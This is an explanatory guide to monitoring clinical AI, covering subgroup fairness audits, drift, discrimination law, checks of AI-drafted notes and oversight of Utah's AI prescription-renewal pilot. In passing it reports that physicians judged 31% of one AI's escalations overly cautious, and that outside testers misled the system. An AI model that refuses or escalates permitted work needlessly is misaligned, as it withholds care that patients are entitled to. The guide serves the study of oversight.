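Allocating scarce care requires a different check, calibration within groups, which means that the same score reflects the same need in every group. If a hospital gives 50 places on a home-nursing programme to the patients with the highest scores, forcing equal sensitivity across groups could put someone at 10% risk ahead of someone at 60%. But calibration alone is not enough. If the average risk in Group B were 15%, a model that scored everyone in the group at 15% would be perfectly calibrated for that group but useless for deciding which of its patients need a nurse.

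### Choosing groups and setting tolerances

Some groups are worth checking for clinical reasons. Age, earlier brain surgery and blood thinners can all affect how a bleed looks or how dangerous it would be to miss. Others, such as groups defined by race, sex or disability, are worth checking because the law protects them and because they have often received worse care. A group's patients may also be concentrated at one clinic or on one old scanner, so the hospital should record each patient's clinic and scanner too.

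Almost every record includes age and sex, but ethnicity is often missing, or a receptionist has guessed it. The hospital should ask patients for their ethnicity and report how many records lack an answer.

The hospital then sets its limits before anyone sees results. For the head CT tool, it might require that sensitivity in each group be no more than 5 percentage points below that of other patients, and at least 85%. It needs the second limit because a gap can also close when the tool gets worse for the group it worked best for.

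### Ten bleeds a month

For a small group, collecting enough cases takes much longer than running the test. The number of bleeds needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For an expected sensitivity (p) of 0.90 and a margin of error (d) of 0.05, the required number of bleeds (n) is about 138. The hospital sees that many in six weeks, but only 10 a month are in patients over 85, so an estimate for that group takes 14 months. A single month of data is weak evidence, because even if the tool's sensitivity for the over-85s were only 80%, it would miss no more than one of their bleeds in 38% of months.

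The simplest option is to wait the full 14 months, but if the vendor updates the software halfway through, the result will combine data from two versions. Pooling data across hospitals is faster, since fourteen similar hospitals could supply 140 such bleeds in a month. However, the pooled figure can hide a problem at one hospital. If sensitivity were 60% at one hospital and 90% at the other thirteen, the pooled figure would be 88%.

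A *hierarchical model* estimates all the groups together and pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average. Suppose the tool flags 7 of 10 bleeds in the over-85s, and the model gives the overall figure of 90% the weight of 40 extra bleeds. The estimate becomes

(7 + 36) ÷ (10 + 40) = 86%

instead of 70%. This prevents a panic over one bad month. It also delays the discovery of a real problem, since a year at 70% (84 of 120 bleeds) would still produce an estimate of 75%.

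In a targeted review, experts spend their time on the groups with the least data. If the over-85s have 100 scans a month, the tool leaves about 86 unflagged, and a radiologist could re-read them all in about three hours. The hospital can also run the past 14 months of this group's scans through the current version of the tool, which supplies about 140 bleeds at once. Rerunning stored scans is probably the best first step for an imaging tool, and the hospital can repeat it after every update, though it has the usual limits of a test on stored scans.

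Testing many groups raises false alarms by chance, as running many control charts does. With ten groups and two measures each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% at the usual 5% level, if the 20 tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by 20 lowers the overall chance to about 5%, but estimating sensitivity to within 5 points at that stricter level requires about 329 bleeds, or 33 months of data for the over-85s. The group-by-group criterion of Feng and colleagues has the same drawback. It is better for a hospital to choose two or three comparisons in advance and treat any other gap as a reason to collect more data.

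Suppose that after 14 months the tool has flagged 116 of 140 bleeds in the over-85s (83%) and 1,134 of 1,260 in everyone else (90%). The gap is 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.6. The tool probably misses a larger share of bleeds in the oldest patients, but the hospital can't tell whether the gap exceeds its 5-point tolerance. The hospital should record the result as unresolved rather than as a pass.

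Meanwhile, someone can review the 24 missed scans. If most came from one scanner, changing the scan protocol may help. If most show thin bleeds, and the tool misses thin bleeds just as often in younger patients, age is not the direct cause. The oldest patients are still affected more often, but the vendor now knows to improve the detection of thin bleeds.

### When the reference standard is biased

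All these comparisons assume that the hospital's diagnoses are equally accurate for every group. Suppose a group had 120 bleeds last year and radiologists reported only 100 of them. If the tool flagged 90 of those 100 and none of the other 20, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but its real sensitivity would be 75%, because the 20 bleeds that both the radiologists and the tool missed would not be counted.

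The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of it in 2019. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's future health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Cost was the wrong measure, since the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care.

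The algorithm's cost predictions were fairly well calibrated for both groups, so an audit that checked only those predictions would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' actual health and found that, at the score where patients were automatically identified for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers changed the algorithm's target to a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

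A hospital should check what its reference standard measures. Admissions, prescriptions and bills show who received care, which may differ from who needed it. For head CT, the scans that experts re-read blind should include some from each patient group.

### How gaps change after deployment

A tool that works equally well for different patient groups at launch can stop doing so later. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on records from 2013 at US Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They tested the models quarter by quarter on almost 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. They left one version of each model unchanged and updated the other whenever its calibration across all patients deteriorated, which led to two updates for death, six for readmission and four for pneumonia.

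The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three models when they were not updated. Updating returned the gap to about its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model and made no difference to it in the pneumonia model. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating it helped both groups but did not close the gap between them.

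A team that monitored only the calibration gap between men and women would have preferred the worse version of the pneumonia model. Without updates, the model's calibration stayed stable for women and got worse for men, which brought the two groups closer together. Updating the model helped men more than women, so the gap was larger than in the unchanged model even though predictions for men were better.

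The study was exploratory, used past records and did not measure harm to patients. Even with national data, some groups were too small for reliable comparison. Women had only 9% of the operations, and in the initial test, the interval for the difference in sensitivity for death ran from 22.5 points worse for women to 21.5 points better. Davis and colleagues could not analyse any racial group other than Black and White patients.

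Updating a model may fail to close gaps in performance between patient groups, and can also create new ones. Guan and colleagues warn that a model retrained on recent patients may lose what it had learned about a particular subgroup, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

A hospital that audits an update can also reach the opposite of the correct conclusion. Ceross and Zhu (2026) explain in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that chance alone makes an absolute gap look too large. If the tool serves two groups equally well, random variation will sometimes favour one and sometimes the other, but the absolute gap is never negative, so the errors do not cancel out. At the example hospital, with 10 bleeds a month in the over-85s and 90 in everyone else, the average monthly gap would be about 8 percentage points even if the true sensitivity were 90% for both groups.

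This inflation is greatest when the true gap is small, which can distort a comparison between two versions of a model. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the old model has no gap and the new one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 observations from one group and 2,000 from the other, audits would measure an average increase of only 3 points. Averaging the results from ten such periods makes the estimate look more precise but does not bring it closer to 5. The hospital should therefore combine the patients from several months before it calculates the gap, and record which group did worse.

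A simulation of 2,000 audits compared two standard ways of building uncertainty intervals from the same data. With a margin of half a point, the first method produced 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and left the other 96% of audits undecided. The second produced 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones, including 13 false findings that updating had reduced the gap. A hospital might well prefer the second method because it gives more answers, so the audit plan should set the method and the margin beforehand.

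Few people have tried continuous charts for this purpose. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM charts to differences in error rates between patient groups, but describes the work as an initial probe that is far from a validated clinical monitoring tool.

### What discrimination law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, these include almost anything that supports a clinical decision, but not software for scheduling or medical coding. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the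 risk of discrimination from each tool. HHS, the federal health department, does not prescribe how hospitals should look for these risks.

The duty to identify tools clearly covers a sepsis predictor that uses the patient's age, but arguably not a head CT tool that uses only the image, even if that tool misses more bleeds in one group. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the CT tool. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

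The law on unintended racial disparities has weakened. In July 2026, HHS removed *disparate-impact* liability, meaning liability for practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. HHS will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change affects only Title VI, and that the Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that individuals could not bring disparate-impact claims under it. Section 1557's protection against race discrimination comes from Title VI, so it is uncertain how far Section 1557 still covers unintended disparities.

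EU law is stricter on this point. A 2000 directive prohibits *indirect* discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in health care. A neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. Nobody has to prove intent. A 2004 directive sets a similar test for sex in access to services. Protection against discrimination by age or disability in health care comes mainly from national law.

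The EU AI Act adds duties to look for unequal performance across patient groups. As Ceross and Zhu note, its rules on risk management and monitoring after sale also cover risks to fundamental rights. Changes proposed in late 2025 could delay or narrow these duties for medical devices. EU law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias under strict safeguards, but a hospital that wants to test a tool it has bought should first establish its own legal basis for using the data.

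### Different thresholds for different groups

A hospital could reduce a gap in sensitivity by using a lower threshold for the group in which the tool misses more cases. Supporters argue that a single threshold is only superficially neutral if it leaves one group with twice as many missed emergencies. Opponents object that two patients with the same risk would be treated differently because of their group.

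Much of the disagreement depends on whether the scores are accurate. Suppose a tool gives women a score of 30% when their real risk is 45%. A lower threshold for women would then treat people with the same real risk alike, though recalibrating the scores would do this more openly. In the earlier example of Groups A and B, the scores were already accurate, so lowering the threshold for Group B would flag hundreds of its patients at 10% risk but none of the Group A patients at the same risk. That might be acceptable if flagged patients get a cheap extra check, but not if they get places on a nursing programme.

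Whether a patient group should have its own threshold depends partly on the characteristic that defines the group. Doctors already use a higher D-dimer threshold to rule out blood clots in older patients, because the normal level rises with age. Race is a much poorer guide to biology. In 2021, US kidney specialists dropped a race adjustment from the standard equation for kidney function. The adjustment had raised the estimates for Black patients, which could delay their referral for a transplant. Explicit racial thresholds are also legally risky. LeadingAge reports that HHS has removed a Title VI provision that let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

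For head CT, the hospital should first try a lower threshold for everyone, or a threshold that varies with a clinical cause, such as the scanner used or earlier surgery. Both options avoid sorting patients by race, and the second may correct the underlying fault.

### When a tool helps most patients but serves one group worse

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) asks whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. *One Size Fits None* (2025) argues that identical performance across patient groups may be unattainable in practice, and that a biased model with clear warnings can still help patients, especially where no other decision support exists. It adds that such transparency must not replace fairness.

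When a tool works less well for one patient group than for others, the hospital needs to know whether that group is also worse off than it would be without the tool. Suppose that before the tool arrived, every patient with a bleed waited 50 minutes for a report. If the wait falls to 25 minutes for most patients and 40 for the over-85s, withdrawing the tool would hurt both groups. The hospital should keep it and press the vendor to improve it.

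If the wait rises to 60 minutes for the over-85s, the tool is harming them. This can easily happen with a worklist, because each flagged scan moves ahead of the unflagged ones, including those with bleeds that the tool missed. Switching the tool off for the over-85s alone would make their wait even longer, since none of their scans would then move up the list. The department would have to prioritize their scans in another way, as it might for children, or stop using the flags to order the list.

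Warning radiologists that the tool is less reliable in patients over 85 would do little here. They might read those scans more carefully once they open them, but the harm comes from the time the scans spend waiting.

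## Overseeing AI that writes clinical text or acts without prior approval

A hospital can count the mistakes an AI tool makes in detecting bleeds on head CTs by having someone read the scans carefully. Mistakes in AI-written clinic notes are harder to count because two good doctors could see the same patient and write quite different notes, both safe to rely on.

Suppose the 74-year-old woman with the thin bleed returns to the clinic after three weeks. The doctor uses an *AI scribe*, software that records a consultation and drafts the note. As the woman gets up to leave, she mentions that she has restarted her blood thinner. The draft leaves this out, but every sentence in it is true, so the doctor reads it through, sees nothing wrong and signs. Clinicians already miss many errors in AI-drafted messages, and omissions are even harder to notice.

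The language model that writes clinic notes may also write referral letters, discharge summaries and patient instructions, each of which needs different facts. A hospital that has tested only the notes knows little about how well the model writes the other documents. The vendor can also replace the underlying model on its own servers, and the earlier test results then apply to a product the hospital no longer uses.

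### Checking a note against the recording

| Error | In the recording | In the draft note |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Nobody tests her balance | "Balance normal" |
| Altered | She takes a tablet twice a day | "Once daily" |
| Misattributed | Her sister had a stroke | "History of stroke" |
| Omitted | She has restarted her blood thinner | Nothing |

A reviewer can find the first three errors by taking each statement in the note and looking for its source in the recording. To find the fourth, the reviewer has to start from the recording and look for each important fact in the note. The two checks give different measures:

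support = statements in the note that the recording backs up ÷ all statements in the note

coverage = important facts in the recording that appear in the note ÷ all important facts in the recording

A note that read only "Patient seen today" would have perfect support and almost no coverage. Measuring coverage also requires someone to decide which facts are important. They should decide before reading the draft, or it will influence what they listen for.

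Asgari and colleagues (2025) made both checks in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Clinicians compared 450 AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts. They classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences in the notes | 12,999 | 191 (1.5%) | 84 |
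| Transcript sentences wrongly left out | 49,590 | 1,712 (3.5%) | 286 |

The percentages look small because each consultation contains many sentences, but there were about 19 major unsupported sentences and 64 major omissions per 100 notes. The notes came from 18 experiments with different prompts and methods, some of which worked much better than others, so these are not the error rates of a finished product. Most of the major errors were omissions, which a hospital would have missed if it checked only for unsupported sentences.

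Human notes contain errors too. *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) compared physicians' and a model's summaries of 100 hospital stays. Blinded reviewers found an average of 2.9 errors in the model's summaries and 1.8 in the physicians'. They rated the potential for harm as low in both, though higher for the model. The study used a GPT-4 model that is now well out of date, but its design is still worth copying, because a hospital that never checks its doctors' notes can't tell whether an AI scribe has made them worse.

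Few hospitals could check every note this way. If one note in 50 has a serious error, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. Reviewers can find more errors by adding visits where errors seem more likely or more dangerous, such as those with an interpreter or several changes of medication. They should report the results from these visits separately, since including them would make the overall error rate look too high. Reviewers can do these checks only if the hospital keeps the recording after the doctor signs the note.

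The hospital can also keep a set of recordings, with patients' consent and a clinician's list of essential facts for each, and run them through each new version of the vendor's model before anyone relies on it.

### A second model as judge

A language model can do some of this checking. The hospital gives it the source, the draft and a set of criteria, and it returns a score or a verdict on each statement.

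VeriFact (Chung et al., 2025) splits a summary into simple statements, searches the patient's record for relevant passages and asks a model whether they support each statement. In a test on 13,290 statements from accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays, it matched the clinicians' agreed verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while clinicians matched one another on at most 88.5%. These figures are not quite comparable, because agreeing on a verdict removes some of the individual clinicians' errors and makes it easier to match. VeriFact also checks only what the summary contains, so it would not find the missing blood thinner.

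In another 2025 study, by Croxford and colleagues, models scored whole summaries of patients' records for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.82 for agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect, and took 22 seconds per summary.

High agreement can hide poor error detection, because most statements are correct. In a hypothetical example, a judge catches 90% of wrong statements and wrongly questions 5% of correct ones. In 100 notes of 30 statements each, with 1.5% of the statements wrong, it would catch about 40 of the 45 errors and raise about 148 false alarms. It would be right on about 95% of statements, but only about a fifth of its warnings would be justified. A judge like this could help choose notes for expert review, but doctors would soon tire of it if it interrupted them before every signature.

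The judge may also share the writer's blind spots, especially if both use the same underlying model. Before relying on a judge, the hospital should test it on notes in which clinicians have found real errors, including omissions.

### When the system acts

A wrong note can still sit harmlessly in the record until someone relies on it, whereas a wrong prescription may reach the patient the same day. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends that systems which carry out several steps have limited permissions, records that people can audit, ways to recover from errors and a route to a human. There are several ways to place a person over such a system:

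| Design | What the overseer sees | Time to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician signs off each case (Google's AMIE) | The AI's summary, proposed diagnoses and plan | As long as the patient can safely wait | The patient gets no individual advice |
| Physicians review early cases, then samples (Utah's prescription pilot) | The AI's interview and decision | At first, no limit; later, until the patient takes the drug | At first, no prescription; later, the prescription stands |
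| The patient supervises (automated insulin delivery) | Glucose level, trend, insulin delivered, alarms | Minutes to a few hours | The controller continues within its limits |

### A physician's signature before any advice

AMIE is a Google research system that holds diagnostic conversations with patients. Vedadi and colleagues tested a restricted version, g-AMIE, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but may not give individual advice. It writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a primary care physician later reviews the write-up and decides what to tell the patient.

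A randomised study with 60 simulated cases compared g-AMIE with a group of primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restriction. The overseeing physicians strongly preferred g-AMIE's work. It did better at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing plans, and the final decisions were better too. Oversight also took less time than physicians had needed for whole consultations in earlier work.

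The comparison disadvantaged the human clinicians, who do not normally take a history by text and then withhold their opinion. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. A physician's preference for a write-up is also weak evidence that the physician would catch its errors. If g-AMIE never asked the 74-year-old woman about blood thinners, its summary could still look complete, and the overseer would be in the same position as the doctor who signed the scribe's note.

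Requiring a physician's signature keeps bad advice from reaching the patient while the physician is busy, but it also delays good advice. A patient who describes crushing chest pain can't wait for approval, so such a system needs an emergency message it can send immediately. The simulated study could not show how long real patients would wait, or how carefully a physician would read the fortieth case of the day.

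### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot went live in January 2026 under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed this agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

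The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the details against a national prescription network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

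Physicians withdraw in stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. This is only indirect evidence, because treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

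The pilot was still in its first stage about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

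The rise from 91% to 97% is less reassuring than it looks because the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI, so the extra review could raise the score but never lower it. A fair test would also send some of the agreed renewals to a second physician. Both physicians also reviewed information that the AI had gathered, so they might not have known about a symptom it failed to ask about. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered in May whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* later listed better record access, the removal of one drug and an independent evaluation among the pilot's improvements.

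At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated no disagreement between its AI and a physician above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found weaknesses when someone deliberately tried to mislead the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

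Doctors' groups objected strongly. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the pilot only after it began, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who skip it may spend years on outdated treatment. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every decision. That was a good defence of the first stage, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later stages.

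The plan for the second stage is unclear. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires review of renewals for all 1,000 patients. The agreement lasts only 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

State approval doesn't settle whether federal law allows these systems either. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But a state cannot waive federal law, as the law professor Sara Gerke points out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Gerke was commenting on a newer Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, a physician reviews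 the prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

### A patient who supervises an insulin pump

Automated insulin delivery systems have to adjust doses without waiting for someone to approve each change. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and an algorithm raises or lowers the flow of insulin from a pump. In most systems the patient still has to tell the system about meals. The patient can see the glucose level and its trend on a pump or phone, and alarms sound when the level is too low or too high.

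Good trial evidence supports one such system. Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to automated insulin delivery or to a pump with a sensor but no automatic control. Over six months, the share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it.

Insulin delivery suits this design because the sensor soon shows the effect of each adjustment, and the software can limit how much insulin it gives automatically. If glucose falls while the patient is asleep, the pump can reduce or stop the flow. But it cannot take back insulin it has already delivered, so the patient may still need to eat sugar or, in an emergency, get help from another person. The pump also cannot safely stop insulin for long, because a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the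 blood, within hours.

The patient and the algorithm also usually rely on the same sensor. If it reads too high, the pump may give too much insulin while the screen shows nothing alarming. A finger-prick test is an independent check, but the patient needs a reason to do one, such as feeling shaky. Gaube and colleagues note that taking over safely requires enough awareness of the situation. A sleeping patient does not have that awareness until an alarm wakes them.

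Tools used for supervision can also cause harm. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of the iPhone app that patients used with its insulin pumps. The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could stop insulin delivery. The FDA's notice listed 224 injuries.

### How much a clean record can justify

The Utah pilots reduce physicians' review as successful cases accumulate. If reviewers find no harmful errors in n cases, the highest error rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

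(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Cases without a harmful error | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose that one renewal in 5,000 causes serious harm. Reviewers would have a 78% chance of seeing none in 1,250 cases. If the system then issued 10,000 renewals a month, about two patients a month would be harmed, and a 5% sample would have only a 10% chance of including either case. After a year, there would still be a 29% chance that the reviewers had seen none of the 24. (The harm rate and the volume are invented.)

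The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful error. If they recognise half, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. It further assumes that the cases are independent and similar to future ones, which is doubtful in Utah. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. Several renewals for one patient provide less information than the same number for different people.

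The mix of drugs is a bigger problem. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), so the first 250 patients average little more than one per drug. The list includes melatonin and vitamin C, but also the blood thinner apixaban and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. A clean record on mostly allergy tablets and vitamins would be almost no evidence that the AI renews flecainide safely. Physicians could stop reviewing renewals of low-risk drugs early, while every renewal of a dangerous drug would still need their approval.

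Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists what to measure at each stage but sets no pass mark. In a second renewal pilot, run by Legion and limited to psychiatric drugs, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% agreement would not have met either threshold, although the two pilots may not count agreement in the same way. Legion's rule allows at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests, so a system whose decisions physicians would reject 3% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of passing that stage.

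Explicit pass marks are better than none, because they stop a company or regulator from deciding afterwards that the results were good enough. But the American College of Physicians argues that agreement alone does not show that a tool is safe for independent use. An agreement rate counts a disagreement over a vitamin the same as one over a blood thinner, and physicians can agree with the AI and both be wrong. Before reducing review, the state should also compare data on what happened to patients, such as emergency visits and missed laboratory tests, with the same data for ordinary renewals. Ordinary care is the right comparison because clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and a patient who can't get a renewal may go without the drug.

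Testers can deliberately submit dangerous cases that rarely turn up by chance. Suppose they submit 300 simulated requests from patients who should not receive their drug, and the system stops every one. By the same formula, it would miss at most about 1% of such requests. If one real request in 200 is like this, at most about one renewal in 20,000 would be a miss. Showing the same thing with ordinary cases would take 60,000 in a row without a miss. The estimate depends on how closely the simulated patients resemble real ones and on whether the testers have thought of the right dangers.

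The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The acne pilot excludes severe cases and tablets, and the AI can choose only from treatments people have approved in advance. A rash from the wrong cream is usually reversible, so 100 cases might be enough to justify moving to daily review, but they would not be enough to justify letting a system renew blood thinners on its own.

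All of this evidence applies to the version that physicians reviewed. In Doctronic's early results, physicians considered 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients an unnecessary delay, but the AI would also approve cases it used to pass to a physician, so the count of clean cases should restart for any drug the change affects.

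## Deciding when to intervene and what to do

When monitoring reveals a possible fault in an AI system, a hospital can do many things short of switching it off. The best choice depends on how likely the fault is, how much harm it could do, and how well clinicians would manage without the system. An action that protects patients from the fault can also harm them, for example by making them wait longer for a report.

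### The possible actions

For the example head CT tool, the options might look like this, from the mildest to the most drastic:

| Action | Who can take it | How fast | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | Reporting radiologist | Seconds | The output may have been right |
| Add review | Clinical lead for radiology | Hours | Takes radiologists away from other patients |
| Change the threshold | AI committee, with the vendor | Days to weeks | Fewer false flags usually mean more misses, and the reverse |
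| Exclude some patients | Clinical safety officer | Hours | Those patients may wait longer |
| Roll back to the previous version | Vendor, at the hospital's request | Hours, if the vendor kept it | Brings back faults that the update had fixed |
| Retrain | Vendor | Weeks to months | The new model may learn from bad data or get worse for some patients |
| Suspend | On-call radiologist for one shift; clinical safety officer for longer | Minutes | Everyone loses the tool's help |
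| Retire | AI committee | Weeks | The loss is permanent, and other software may depend on the tool |

Suspension is one of the most drastic actions but also one of the fastest, so a hospital may need to suspend a tool first and repair it afterwards.

An override should be the easiest action, but it can be hard once a protocol has turned an AI output into an order. Scientific American describes an AI-generated alert that led to an order for fluids for a patient with damaged kidneys. A nurse objected, and the dispute escalated until a physician who overheard it ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The nurse believed this had averted a life-threatening complication. The hospital would not comment. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for "frictionless" overrides. In addition to an on-screen override button, the protocol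 should let a nurse hold an order prompted by an AI alert until a physician has seen the patient.

Changing a threshold, recalibrating and retraining fix different faults. A new threshold changes how many scans the tool flags, and recalibration corrects its probabilities. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that recalibration does not change how cases are ranked, while retraining can change both the ranking and the probabilities. If the tool has started to score harmless calcifications above thin bleeds, no threshold will separate them.

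Retraining is also the easiest action to get wrong. If a scanner fault has darkened the images, a model retrained on them may do worse once engineers repair the scanner. Retraining can also harm other models. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with intensive care data in which models that predicted kidney injury and death could impair one another as well as themselves. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore treats retraining as an option only after someone has investigated the cause.

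A rollback is safer if the hospital knows exactly what it is restoring. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) draws on three trials of apps that encouraged exercise, toothbrushing or lower cannabis use. The algorithms kept learning during the trials, so "the previous version" could mean many different things. The paper recommends version control and logs detailed enough to replay a past decision and confirm that the system gives the same answer.

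Hospitals also retire tools that are not dangerous. In *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, Bruce (2026) reports that health systems are dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic, a supplier of health record software, had made redundant. The dropped tools include Renown's AI cameras for preventing falls and Baptist Health's virtual navigator.

### A new threshold for breast screening

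A software upgrade tripled the recall rate of an AI mammography tool. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, recalibrating the tool with a new threshold brought the rate back to what clinicians expected and kept sensitivity high.

The tool ran on stored mammograms from a Scottish screening programme, so it did not affect any woman's care. The college's account merges two problems. The first was that the vendor's preset threshold suited the site poorly, and with it the tool would have recalled nearly half of the women. The second was that upgrading the mammography software raised the recall rate. With a threshold the vendor had fitted to the site, the monthly rate was 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it. The vendor finally set one threshold for the old software and a higher one for the new.

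| | Women recalled, of 45,444 | Cancers flagged, of 303 found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Tool with preset threshold | 21,929 (48%) | 298 |
| Tool with a threshold for each software version | 5,896 (13%) | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5%) | 261 |

The new thresholds avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more cancers. That may well be a good exchange, since the tool still flagged more cancers than the first reader. But a hospital that raised a threshold only to stop excessive flags, without checking the effect on cancer detection, would not know how many more cancers it was missing.

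To recalibrate the tool, the vendor used more than 16,000 screening examinations, then added 35 positive cases because the upgraded machines had produced so few. A clinic using such a tool on patients would need a safe way to work until recalibration was finished.

### When suspension prevents more harm than it causes

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends choosing among responses according to the level of risk. A simple calculation shows how a hospital might do this. (All the numbers are invented.)

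Suppose that radiologists miss 5 of every 100 bleeds when they work without the head CT tool. With a sound tool they miss 3, and with a degraded one they miss 7, because they still trust it. If p is the probability that the tool has degraded, the expected misses per 100 bleeds are

tool on: 3 × (1 − p) + 7 × p = 3 + 4p

tool suspended: 5

Suspension leads to fewer expected misses when 3 + 4p is more than 5, which means when p is above 50%.

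Now suppose the tool has degraded in 5% of months. An alarm sounds in 80% of the months when it has degraded and in 5% of the months when it hasn't. In 1,000 months, the tool would be degraded in 50, and the alarm would sound, on average, in 40 of those and in 47.5 of the other 950. So when the alarm sounds, the chance that the tool has degraded is 40 in 87.5, or about 46%.

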